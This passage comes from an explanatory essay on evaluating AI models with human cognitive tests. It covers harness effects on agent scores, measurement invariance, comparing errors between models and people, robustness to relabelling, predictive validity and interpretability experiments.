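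People also need an interface to take a test, and theirs usually suits them much better. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends designing comparisons around the differences between human and machine cognition. For example, an algorithm doesn't tire over thousands of trials, while a driver looking for pedestrians can't set aside what else she knows about streets. Test results therefore depend on more than ability for both humans and machines.

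A company that buys an AI agent gets both the model and its harness (the surrounding code), so the combined score is the relevant one, provided that the harness also works on the company's own tasks. When the score is used to measure the model's intelligence, the harness needs to be stated too, because changing it can move the score by 37 points. The ARC Prize Foundation has not claimed that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

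### What would show that a human test keeps its meaning

Strictly, a test measures the same thing in people and machines only if a person and a machine of equal ability have the same expected score, a condition called measurement invariance. Researchers can't directly observe whether two abilities are equal, so they have to argue for invariance from several kinds of evidence.

People and machines would have to take the same version of a test, with equivalent instructions and practice. Lampinen seriously attempted this for nested sentences. CogBattery did it only partly. Some of its tasks used the same written questions as the human studies, but many changed the timing, the answer format or what stayed visible.

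If a test measures the same thing in people and models, the same conditions should also make it harder for both, and their mistakes should suggest the same difficulty. Of the six similar earlier evaluations that Hou and colleagues list, only one compared the errors of models and people condition by condition. Their own results mostly count against the test measuring the same thing in both, at least for the models and text versions they used.

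A third kind of evidence is stability when irrelevant details change. A person who understands a bet makes the same choice whether the larger amount is called A or B. Many of the models changed their choice when the labels changed, so they failed this check on that task. The drop in analogy scores when the alphabet was scrambled is less conclusive, because the new version also required more counting.

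Tests on people are credible largely because they predict things outside the test. To establish this for machines, researchers would have to record models' scores on a human test, then check whether those scores predict success at unfamiliar work better than model size or scores on other benchmarks do. They would need to use models that had not been used to choose the test. CogBattery took a step towards this by predicting the scores of model families it had left out, but those scores were on other laboratory tasks, not useful work.

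Researchers can also look inside a machine far more thoroughly than they can look inside a person. Doing this with Nanda's network showed that it had a general method for clock arithmetic before the method showed in its scores. Millière and Rathkopf recommend more such work but warn that finding a recognisable piece of information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test that, an experimenter has to change the mechanism and see whether the answers change as predicted. Such experiments have been easiest in small networks trained on a single task, whereas the human tests that people most want to use on machines cover reasoning, memory and learning together.
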